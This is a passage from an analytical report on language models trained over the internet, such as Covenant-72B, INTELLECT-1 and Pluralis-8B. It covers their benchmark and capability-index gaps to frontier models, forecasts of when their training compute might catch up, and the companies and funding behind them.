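Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are "not fully controlled". Covenant-72B was trained on less text than Llama 2 70B, but probably on better text. Most of it came from DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages that researchers released in 2024, a year after Llama 2. In a short final phase, Covenant AI switched to a higher-quality mixture, 27% of which was instructions with answers. The switch raised scores on the more complex tasks and slightly lowered them on some of the simpler ones. Llama 2 70B would probably have scored higher if Meta had trained it on the same text.

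Covenant AI ran all the tests itself. It used the same software and publicly available weights for every model, so the scores should be comparable and other researchers can check them. But it also chose which models to compare against, and Llama 2 was more than two and a half years old by March 2026. The comparison left out Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, which are about the same size as Covenant-72B and much better than Llama 2.

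Covenant AI also fine-tuned its model into a chat assistant, with more uneven results. Covenant-72B-Chat scored 64.7 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 40.7 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. It also scored 26.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 10.7. But it did worse than the Llama model on two tests of multi-step reasoning, and its score of 39.7 on one of them, MuSR, was slightly below even that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Much of the advantage on IFEval and MATH may come from newer fine-tuning data, which Covenant AI could have used with any base model.

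### Scores on a common index

These tests are too easy to measure the distance to today's best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

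The table shows scores that Epoch AI calculated from data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 100.2 | 90–106 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 106–118 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 122.6 | 117–126 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 123–131 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 129–136 |
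| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 155–160 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |

The frontier has since risen. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place. By November, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, those two models were at the top. Extending Epoch AI's trend line to early December gives about 169.

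INTELLECT-1 is therefore about 66 points below the October scores of 166. Epoch AI's data don't include Covenant-72B, but if it belongs near Llama 2 70B, as the benchmark table suggests, it is a little over 50 points below those scores. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out almost two and a half years apart, differ by 24 points.

Small differences on the index mean little, because each new result can change the scores of older models. Epoch AI put INTELLECT-1 at about 98 in December 2025, 2 points below its current score. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and its score later rose to 166. Revisions of this size hardly affect a gap of 50 points.

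### How many years behind?

Covenant AI released Covenant-72B in March 2026, 32 months after Meta released Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B was already behind the frontier when it came out in July 2023. GPT-4, released four months earlier, scores almost 13 points higher on the index, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. Covenant-72B was therefore more than three years behind the frontier at its release.

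GPT-3.5 Turbo allows a closer estimate. The version from June 2023 has an index score of 113.0, about the same as Llama 2 70B. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an earlier version of GPT-3.5 in November 2022. If that version was about as good, Covenant-72B was 40 months behind. No larger public run has followed, so by December 2026 the lag had grown to about four years.

Covenant-72B was further behind in training compute. Frontier runs growing fivefold a year would take about 4.4 years to grow 1,250-fold, so it used about as much compute as the largest runs of around 2021. It performed better than models from that time because Covenant AI could use newer work by others, including the DCLM text and a design in the style of Meta's Llama 3.

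This also explains why the three measures of the gap look so different. Capability rises slowly with compute, so a 1,000-fold gap in FLOP may be only a few dozen points on an index. The gap looks even smaller on an older test such as HellaSwag, where scores can't exceed 100%. The lag in years reflects both growth in compute and improvements in methods, and small teams can copy published methods much more easily than they can acquire hardware.

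### What the lag leaves out

Saying that Covenant-72B is three or four years behind may make it sound more like GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than it is, because the comparison is based on short multiple-choice questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Covenant AI's tests mostly cover what developers were trying to improve before 2023.

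Covenant-72B was pretrained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words of English, half the maximum for Llama 2. Fine-tuning extended its limit to 8,192 tokens, which is still too short for a long report or a large program.

**Reasoning.** Covenant AI fine-tuned Covenant-72B only on examples without step-by-step reasoning, and reported no reinforcement learning. Frontier companies have relied heavily on reasoning training since late 2024. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. Covenant-72B scored 26.3 on MATH, a much easier test, which suggests that it would solve almost none of FrontierMath's problems.

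Current models can act as agents that use a computer, search the web and work on software for hours. Hong tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Even the best did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. Covenant AI published no results for such tasks. A model with a limit of 8,192 tokens would run out of room early in most of them, because its instructions, the files it reads and its earlier actions must all fit within that limit.

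Post-training could partly close these gaps with far less compute than pretraining needs. The lag in years is therefore a better guide to how well these teams can pretrain a model than to what their finished products can do.

### Slow links or too little compute?

The evidence suggests that internet-trained models are weak mainly because their developers have too little hardware, more than because slow links and unreliable machines make training less effective.

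Pluralis-8B is the most direct test of training on unreliable machines. Its loss was only slightly higher than that of a shorter reference run in a data centre. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, Avraham and colleagues also found that training tolerated some machines being ten times as fast as others. Results got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging.

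The Pluralis reference used the same compression, so comparing against it can't reveal any harm from the compression itself. Compression leaves Pluralis-8B with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an uncompressed model with the same layout would have about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues found no harm from this reduction in their smaller experiments, but they did not train the 12-billion-parameter model for comparison.

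The best evidence on Covenant AI's method is the controlled SparseLoCo experiment with 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Its loss was 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary data parallelism. Making up that difference would take roughly 20% more compute, or between 10% and 30% allowing for rounding. That figure could be higher or lower at 72 billion parameters. K2 provides a weak check at a similar scale. It used 15% more compute than Covenant-72B and had an almost identical average score, but Covenant-72B's better training text could have offset a loss from the slow links.

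Epoch AI points out that INTELLECT-1's index score is close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model that Alibaba trained in the same period with a similar amount of compute. This comparison somewhat favours INTELLECT-1, because Alibaba's model specialises in programming and the index can underrate specialised models.

Closing a 1,250-fold gap would take about ten doublings of compute. A 20% penalty equals about a quarter of one doubling, and even a twofold penalty equals only one. With a perfect network between its peers, Covenant-72B would have gained perhaps 1 to 3 points on the average of the seven tests, and it would still have been years behind the frontier.

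Slow links also hurt indirectly by limiting how much hardware a team can use. Pluralis turned contributors away, partly because additional copies of each stage would have diverged. Covenant-72B's method requires every peer to hold the whole model, which excludes almost everyone without a data-centre server. Some of the compute shortage therefore comes from the training methods, and better methods could reduce it.

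### Open-weight models from data centres

Other developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are much closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days such models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

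Other estimates are similar. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The index scores also support a figure of about four months, since Kimi K3 reached 157.3 in July 2026, 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to pass that level.

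The true gap may be somewhat larger. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make them look better than they are. Even a gap of a year would be much smaller than Covenant-72B's.

Covenant-72B is also open-weight, so publishing the weights doesn't explain why it trails the leading open-weight models. Their developers have large clusters, while Covenant AI depended on about 17 borrowed servers at a time. But doing much better doesn't always take enormous amounts of compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so pretraining it took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is only seven times as much as Covenant-72B took, yet DeepSeek-V3 came out 15 months earlier and scores almost 20 index points higher than Llama 2 70B.

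DeepSeek's advantage came from its design, training text and post-training as well as its hardware, so an internet-distributed team with the same skills might get much closer to the frontier without closing most of the compute gap. For now, a distributed team that wants a strong model has little reason to pretrain one, because it can download a model a few months behind the frontier and continue training it, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3.

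## Forecasts of whether the gap will close

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that internet-distributed training could work at frontier scale but probably would not attract a frontier amount of computing power this decade. The forecast compares the growth of the largest internet-distributed runs, about 600,000-fold since 2020 or roughly 20-fold a year, with that of frontier runs, about fivefold a year.

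The frontier growth rate is well supported, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. The rate for training over the internet is less well supported. Growing 600,000-fold at 20 times a year takes 4.4 years, but if that growth took five full years, the rate was only 14 times a year. The trend also started from a very small base. Dividing the largest runs of 2025 by 600,000 gives at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 could do in under an hour.

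### When the two trends would meet

If internet-distributed runs grow 20-fold each year and frontier runs fivefold, the gap between them shrinks fourfold a year. Since 4<sup>5</sup> is about 1,000 and 4<sup>5.5</sup> is about 2,000, a gap of 1,000 would close in five years and a gap of 2,000 in five and a half. Epoch AI gives the second figure, which puts the meeting point in mid-2031. The general formula is:

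years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(growth of internet-distributed runs ÷ growth of frontier runs)

The table shows how the answer changes with each input.

| Yearly growth, internet-distributed | Yearly growth, frontier | Years to close a gap of 1,000 | Years to close a gap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5 times | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 times | 4 times | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 20 times | 6 times | 5.7 | 6.3 |
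| 14 times | 5 times | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 times | 5 times | Never | Never |

The forecast depends much less on the size of the gap than on how fast internet-distributed runs grow. Doubling the gap delays its closing by six months, and the sixfold penalty that Epoch AI estimates for 10,000 replicas would delay it by 1.3 years. Halving the growth rate would double the time until the gap closes.

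The frontier might also slow down. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in frontier training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and a 2,000-fold gap would close in 4.4 years. Companies could make up for this by using more chips.

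### The runs since the forecast

If training compute had grown 20-fold a year from Consilience, which Nous Research trained in 2025, the largest run over the internet would have used at least 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, which still seems to be the largest such run, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is 1.7 times as much as Consilience but a twelfth of what the trend implies. Pluralis-8B came later but was smaller than both because it was a test of weak hardware.

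Over a longer period, the 16 months between the releases of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, training compute grew eightfold, or about 4.8 times a year. Compute at the frontier has grown at least as fast, so the gap would never close at these rates.

One slow year doesn't prove that fast growth is over. A few companies set all the records, so a single well-funded run could return growth to its earlier trend. But the longer the pause lasts, the larger that run has to be. By December 2027, it would need at least 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 240 times as much as Covenant-72B.

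Hardware and money look like the main obstacles to further growth, as Epoch AI expected. Covenant AI had trouble filling its places, Nous Research ended Consilience early, and Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster, but none of the companies seems to have stopped growing because it hit a technical limit. Early growth was cheap because it meant moving from toy experiments to a few rented servers. Growing by another factor of 20 would take about 340 servers like those used for Covenant-72B, and a further factor of 20 would take 6,800.

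Marin, an open project at the non-profit Open Athena, got its compute more simply, from a single donor, so it didn't have to recruit contributors or check their work. The compute was a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a staff of ten training a model that uses 23 billion parameters per token on 18 trillion tokens of text. That comes to about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

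### How much hardware a network could attract

To estimate how far internet-distributed runs could grow, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks.

- **Folding@home.** At its peak, volunteers' machines reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4.
- **Bitcoin.** The network made about 943 quintillion guesses per second, and equipment for each quintillion cost about $30 million, for a total of nearly $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could do a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

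Epoch AI concludes that future runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. At the current growth of 20 times a year, runs would reach those ceilings in 1.3 to 2.8 years, rather than the three to six years Epoch AI estimates. Its estimate matches fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks. Using that rate here makes sense only if the ceilings also rise fivefold every year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar improves by only 49% a year. If the ceilings rose at that rate, the current growth could last 1.5 to 3.3 years.

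Fast growth would therefore reach these ceilings well before the two trends meet in 2031. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would use about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, more than 1,000 times the Bitcoin ceiling.

#### Would volunteers be enough?

Folding@home peaked early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people had an unusually strong reason to help. Training also requires more of each machine than Folding@home did. Pluralis-8B needed GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any gaming card had in 2020.

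On the other hand, today's GPUs are much faster. Dividing Pluralis-8B's training compute by the run's length and its roughly 104 active nodes gives about 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second per node, ten times the average for the 280,000 GPUs in Folding@home. A network of 280,000 nodes as fast as Pluralis's could do about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. But Pluralis had room for only about 60 contributors at a time, and no experiment suggests that its method would work with thousands of times as many.

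#### Who would pay?

None of the $30 billion of Bitcoin mining equipment could train a model, because its chips can only make guesses for the Bitcoin network. The comparison shows only how much money a decentralised network can attract when it pays well. The $30 billion is about 200 times the $145 million that six leading startups in internet-distributed training had raised by 2025.

Bitcoin also has two advantages over a training network. Its software can check a miner's result almost instantly and pay for it automatically, whereas Covenant AI had to test how each update affected the model. Because mining chips have no other use, their owners give up no other income by mining. The owner of a B200 can rent it to any AI company, so a training network has to pay at least the market price.

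That would be expensive at frontier scale. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run, the largest known, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. One H100 doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second would need about 350 million hours for that. INTELLECT-1's contributors paid around $20 an hour, or $2.50 per GPU if that price was for a server with eight. At that rate, the run would cost almost $900 million, not counting any extra compute needed because of using many replicas.

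Whoever funds large-scale training would have to expect their money back. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model, so the contributors can't charge much for it. Pluralis could avoid this problem by selling access to a model that no contributor has a complete copy of, but no network has yet shown that such sales can pay for large-scale training. The alternative is to pay contributors in a cryptocurrency, which works only as long as investors want to hold it.

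Idle chips might be cheaper. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and the leading AI companies probably use less than half the world's AI computing power. But Epoch AI also expects that their share may grow a lot within a few years. World capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If internet-distributed runs grew 20-fold a year, their share of that capacity would have to grow about sixfold a year. Covenant-72B used so little of it that this could continue for a while, but not for long.

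### The optimists' case

Writing for Pluralis, Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that a decentralised network could grow larger than any company's data centres. Long accepts that volunteers would not be enough, because Folding@home at its peak had about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta alone planned to buy in 2024. Networks that pay their participants can grow much larger. Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as Meta's planned 350,000 H100s would draw.

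Such a network could start by fine-tuning small models that people already want, then take on larger jobs as it attracted more machines. Long expects it to save money on cooling and to use cheap power in places too small for a data centre. But Long considers the price of training secondary because, if larger runs keep producing better models, whoever assembles the most computing power will have the best model, and customers will pay for it.

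The comparison with Bitcoin looks much weaker in dollars than in watts, because mining equipment costs much less per watt than AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the money spent on Bitcoin's equipment would buy only about one gigawatt of AI data centre. That was about four times Meta's 2024 purchase, compared with 70 times when measured in watts, and the largest single data centres are now approaching that size.

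More recently, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) describes decentralised training as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Brukhman runs CoinFund, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, and was an early investor in decentralised AI. The prediction would follow from Epoch AI's growth rates, but the runs published by July 2026 had fallen well below that trend.

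Gensyn, which also has a commercial interest, argues that the leading companies will run short of chips. It expects a single future frontier run to need about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. A shortage would give these companies a reason to look for scattered hardware. But it would also raise the rent chip owners could charge, and the companies could outbid a volunteer project.

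#### Large companies can use the same methods

Better methods for slow links would also help frontier companies. Epoch AI doubts that these companies will train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres. But they can use the same methods between their own sites, and Google has already tried this with DiLoCo. Epoch AI estimates that the 10-gigawatt network it outlined could do a run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and about 17 times the Bitcoin ceiling.

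Small teams would gain more from better methods because their network links are slower. Better methods could reduce the compute these teams waste, but would not give them more hardware than their competitors.

Physical limits on large clusters might help smaller developers more. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that training runs above 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP can't use their chips efficiently if they must finish within three months, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. If training compute grows fivefold a year, frontier runs would reach that size in early 2028. If they stopped growing then, smaller developers would have a fixed target.

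But that target would be almost seven times the Bitcoin ceiling, and the limit may not hold. Epoch AI calculates that larger batches could raise the limit to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. The estimate also assumes that all chips combine their results at every step. Companies could relax that requirement with methods like DiLoCo, so the research that makes internet-distributed training possible could also help them exceed the limit.

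### How fast the frontier moved in 2026

The largest data centres kept growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated their size at about 300,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. By November 2026, the largest it knew of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million. But more hardware did not always lead to larger training runs.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and some much less. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

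A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used only about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. A small team with 200 times Covenant AI's compute might still not match it, because Anthropic has not published its best methods and believes they are more efficient than its competitors'. The word "most" also allows for much larger runs. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the statement, commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that the Fable and Mythos models probably used more, and guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

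OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code, and these figures also point to faster progress in pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for the evaluator METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

That may overstate the change in the frontier's pace. First, OpenAI may have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated improvements together. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the later model was far more capable. Second, the test contains little text, and changes in how the models split text into tokens could affect the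 results.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes those gains, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Mantell and Stewart reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, above the earlier trend. None of these measures shows the frontier slowing enough to make it easier to catch.

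### Matching today's frontier, or the frontier of the day

A small team could one day train a model as good as today's best and still be years behind, because the best models would have improved by then. The table shows how long it would take to match today's best models and to catch up with the frontier, counting from December 2026. It starts from Covenant-72B's training compute and ignores the limits on hardware. The last column assumes that frontier runs now use 5,000 to 6,500 times as much compute as Covenant-72B and that their compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

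| Yearly growth, internet-distributed | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as for Grok 4 | The frontier of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 6.1–6.3 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years | 3.0 years | 12–13 years |
| 5 times | 3.3 years | 4.3 years | Never |

Even if the compute used in the largest internet training runs grows 20-fold a year, the projected date for matching the frontier has moved from mid-2031 to early 2033, because no record run in the past year kept up with that trend. If the largest frontier runs are still no bigger than Grok 4's, the date would be around the end of 2031. Fixed targets are much closer. A target of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is below the Bitcoin ceiling, though still five times the Folding@home ceiling.

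Better algorithms make it easier for small teams to reach a fixed level of capability, but harder to catch up with the frontier. Nesov guesses that improvements in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given level of pretraining about threefold. If small teams could copy an improvement of that size every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, which is less than the Folding@home ceiling. Epoch AI expects such gains, together with better chips, to keep internet-distributed models from falling very far behind. But the leading companies get the improvements first and can use them on far more hardware.

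If the lag stayed at about four years, a team training over the internet would match today's best models around the end of 2030. If the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it would by then be 56 points higher, roughly the difference between Llama 2 70B and the best models of late 2026. The team could catch up only if the leading companies slowed down or stopped, for example under a treaty that limited frontier training.

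## Who builds these systems and where they work

Small companies with outside investors design and run most of these systems, and their researchers usually publish under their own names. The main papers on DeMo, INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have 36 authors in total, 27 of whom worked for the company that led the project. The people who lend hardware are harder to identify because many use only an online handle in public.

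### Who wrote the papers

The table shows where the authors worked at the time. No one appears on more than one of the four lists.

| Paper | Authors | Staff of the lead company | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo, first version (2024) | 3 | 2 at Nous Research | 1 independent researcher |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 12 | 7 at Prime Intellect | 3 at Arcee AI, 1 at Hugging Face, 1 at Together AI |
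| Covenant-72B (2026) | 9 | 6 at Covenant AI | 2 at Mila, 1 with no affiliation given |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 12 | 12 at Pluralis Research | None |

The independent researcher on DeMo was Diederik Kingma, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-inventor of Adam, the method that AdamW modifies. He had joined Anthropic by the time the paper came out, but Peng and colleagues state in a footnote that he did the work before joining, in a personal capacity. The paper is therefore not evidence that Anthropic helped develop DeMo.

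INTELLECT-1 had five authors from other companies that work on open models. One of them, Max Ryabinin of Together AI, was also lead author of *SWARM Parallelism*, the 2023 paper on keeping a pipeline running when machines drop out.

The two academics on Covenant-72B came from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. One of them, Benjamin Thérien, had also co-written the SparseLoCo paper. The Covenant-72B paper lists no affiliation for another of its authors, Quentin Anthony.

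Pluralis relied least on outsiders. All 12 authors listed the company as their affiliation, and some had led its earlier papers on the methods that Agora combines, including subspace networks.

### How well an author list measures a team

Author lists leave out some of the people a training run depends on. DeMo's three authors designed an algorithm, but Nous Research also needed people to build the Psyche network, connect it to a blockchain and keep Consilience running. The DeMo paper doesn't indicate how many people did this work.

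Author lists also leave out advisers. In their acknowledgements, Jaghouar and colleagues thank six people for ideas about the software behind INTELLECT-1, such as how to handle failures and save copies of the model. One of the six persuaded the team to change the tool that divides the model among GPUs, which solved some of the memory problems. The team also thanks Arthur Douillard, DiLoCo's lead author.

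An author list can also overstate the size of the pretraining team. Arcee AI supplied the tools for INTELLECT-1's post-training, so the three Arcee authors may have worked mainly on that stage. Without them, the list would have nine names. Academic co-authors may likewise have helped with the method but had little to do with running the machines.

Prime Intellect's report on INTELLECT-2, published five months after the INTELLECT-1 report, gives some idea of how stable its team was. The 13 people it credits as the "Prime Intellect Team" are all seven of the company's authors from the INTELLECT-1 report and six new ones.

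The lists suggest that Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis have core teams of 6 to 13 employees, with a few outside collaborators. The real figures could be higher, because companies don't always credit the engineers who keep a training run going.

These teams are small for the size of the models they trained. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a 2020 paper with 31 authors, took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, somewhat less than Covenant-72B. The comparison is rough, since some of the 31 people tested the model or studied its social effects instead of training it. OpenAI was also doing something new, while Covenant AI could use a published model design, free software and a ready-made collection of text.

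### The people who lend hardware

INTELLECT-1's acknowledgements list 26 of its 30 compute contributors. Five are recognisable organisations: Arcee AI, Hugging Face, Autonolas, Hyperbolic and SemiAnalysis. Almost all the others are online handles, several of which refer to cryptocurrency, and none of the handles appears in the author list. Arcee AI and Hugging Face supplied both hardware and authors, so for companies the core team and the contributors sometimes overlap.

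Nous Research depended more on commercial suppliers. Its 15-billion-parameter test ran on machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. These contributors are identifiable companies, though the network is supposed to open to hobbyists eventually.

Contributors who are anonymous to the public may still be identifiable to companies involved in the run. INTELLECT-2 contributors registered under cryptographic addresses, which need not reveal a name, but Prime Intellect could see the internet address of every machine through its central software. Each Covenant-72B peer needed a Cloudflare account because it had to upload its updates to its own storage space there. Contributors who rented servers for the run would also have had an account with the rental company.

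Many people in this field use a handle as a second professional name, so using one doesn't always mean that someone wants to stay anonymous. DeMo, for example, lists the handles of its two Nous Research authors next to their real names on the first page.

### Prime Intellect: from borrowed machines to paying customers

Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann founded Prime Intellect, which sold access to computing power from early on. It opened a marketplace for GPUs on 1 July 2024, ten days before it released OpenDiLoCo and three months before it began training INTELLECT-1.

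The titles of Prime Intellect's blog posts show how its interests changed. Between April 2024 and July 2025, 11 of 17 titles described something as distributed, global or collaborative. The next 17 posts, up to early June 2026, had no such titles. They announced hosted tests for models, a collection of training tasks, and Lab, a service customers use to train their own models.

Investors became much more interested after this change. Prime Intellect raised $15 million in February 2025 and $130 million in July 2026, the latter at a $1 billion valuation. Radical Ventures led the second round, and the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell took part, according to Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. The announcement reports total funding of over $150 million and more than 6,000 customers.

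Prime Intellect also reports annualised revenue of over $100 million. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12, so it may have earned less than that over the past year. Some of this revenue probably goes to the data centres whose chips it resells.

Prime Intellect tells investors that pretraining concentrated frontier AI in a few laboratories, but that reinforcement learning lets other companies train models for their own needs. One customer, the finance software company Ramp, used Lab to train a 35-billion-parameter model that finds answers in spreadsheets. INTELLECT-1 was meant to make large clusters unnecessary, but Prime Intellect now plans to build "ever-larger compute clusters".

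Prime Intellect calls itself "a small team" without giving a number. It was hiring in four areas in July, and in October it bought Moondream, a startup founded in Seattle. Moondream's founders, who previously worked in Amazon's cloud business, will lead Prime Intellect's work on running models (Bishop, 2026, *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*). Buying a company is a quick way to add skilled people, and it also means the INTELLECT papers name a shrinking share of the staff.

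### Nous Research: from proof to product

Nous Research is best known for Hermes, a series of models it makes by post-training other companies' base models. By the time it announced Psyche, people had downloaded Hermes models over 50 million times. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who co-wrote the DeMo paper, were the company's chief scientist and chief technology officer, so its senior staff developed the method themselves.

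After Consilience, Nous Research put performance ahead of proving that the method worked, and used Psyche for smaller jobs. The company says that such runs take place "with no human intermediary", because a program on a blockchain coordinates them. The phrase applies to how machines join a run and receive their work, but the company's staff still decide which models to train, on what text and for how long.

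Nous Research raised $90 million in October 2026 to sell its Hermes agent to businesses. Like Prime Intellect, it attracted its largest known investment for a product that customers can use no matter which machines trained the underlying model.

### Covenant AI: paid in tokens

Sam Dare founded Covenant AI and co-wrote the Covenant-72B paper as Samuel Dare. The company ran three projects on the Bittensor network. It says Templar was for pretraining, Basilica for renting out computing power and Grail for post-training.

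Bittensor supports projects like these by issuing them new tokens of its cryptocurrency, TAO. These payments were Covenant AI's income, according to Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%*. The team therefore depended on both the price of TAO and the rules of a network it didn't control.

The arrangement broke down in April 2026, the month after the company released its model. Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending the payments, taking away the team's control of its community channels and selling tokens to pressure it. Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments and had not forced the company out (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement,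 then recovered slightly.

The Block reported at the time that Dare said the team would continue its work outside Bittensor and soon announce new projects. No larger public run has followed. The company may be working on something it hasn't published, or be short of money or hardware. When it left Bittensor, it lost its income and its easiest access to people who would lend it servers.

The people who trained Covenant-72B are the clearest case of a team that has lost its support but still knows how to train such a model. Much of what they learned is public.

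### Pluralis Research: a company built around one idea

Alexander Long founded Pluralis to develop Protocol Learning, the company's method of splitting a model among contributors. The venture capital firms USV and CoinFund led its first funding round, which raised $7.6 million, about a twentieth of Prime Intellect's total.

Pluralis has stayed closest to the original aim of training on other people's machines. Its investors are betting partly that contributors could jointly own a model and earn money from it. Jake Brukhman, who heads CoinFund, made one of the optimistic forecasts about decentralised training. Avraham and colleagues present splitting the model as a way both to fit it on small GPUs and to keep its value among the people who trained it.

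Together, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis have raised at least $248 million, counting only the amounts given here. That is a lot for hobbyists, but at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that INTELLECT-1's contributors seem to have paid, it would cover only a little over a quarter of the cost of training Grok 4, a frontier model, even if none of it went to salaries.

### Where the know-how came from

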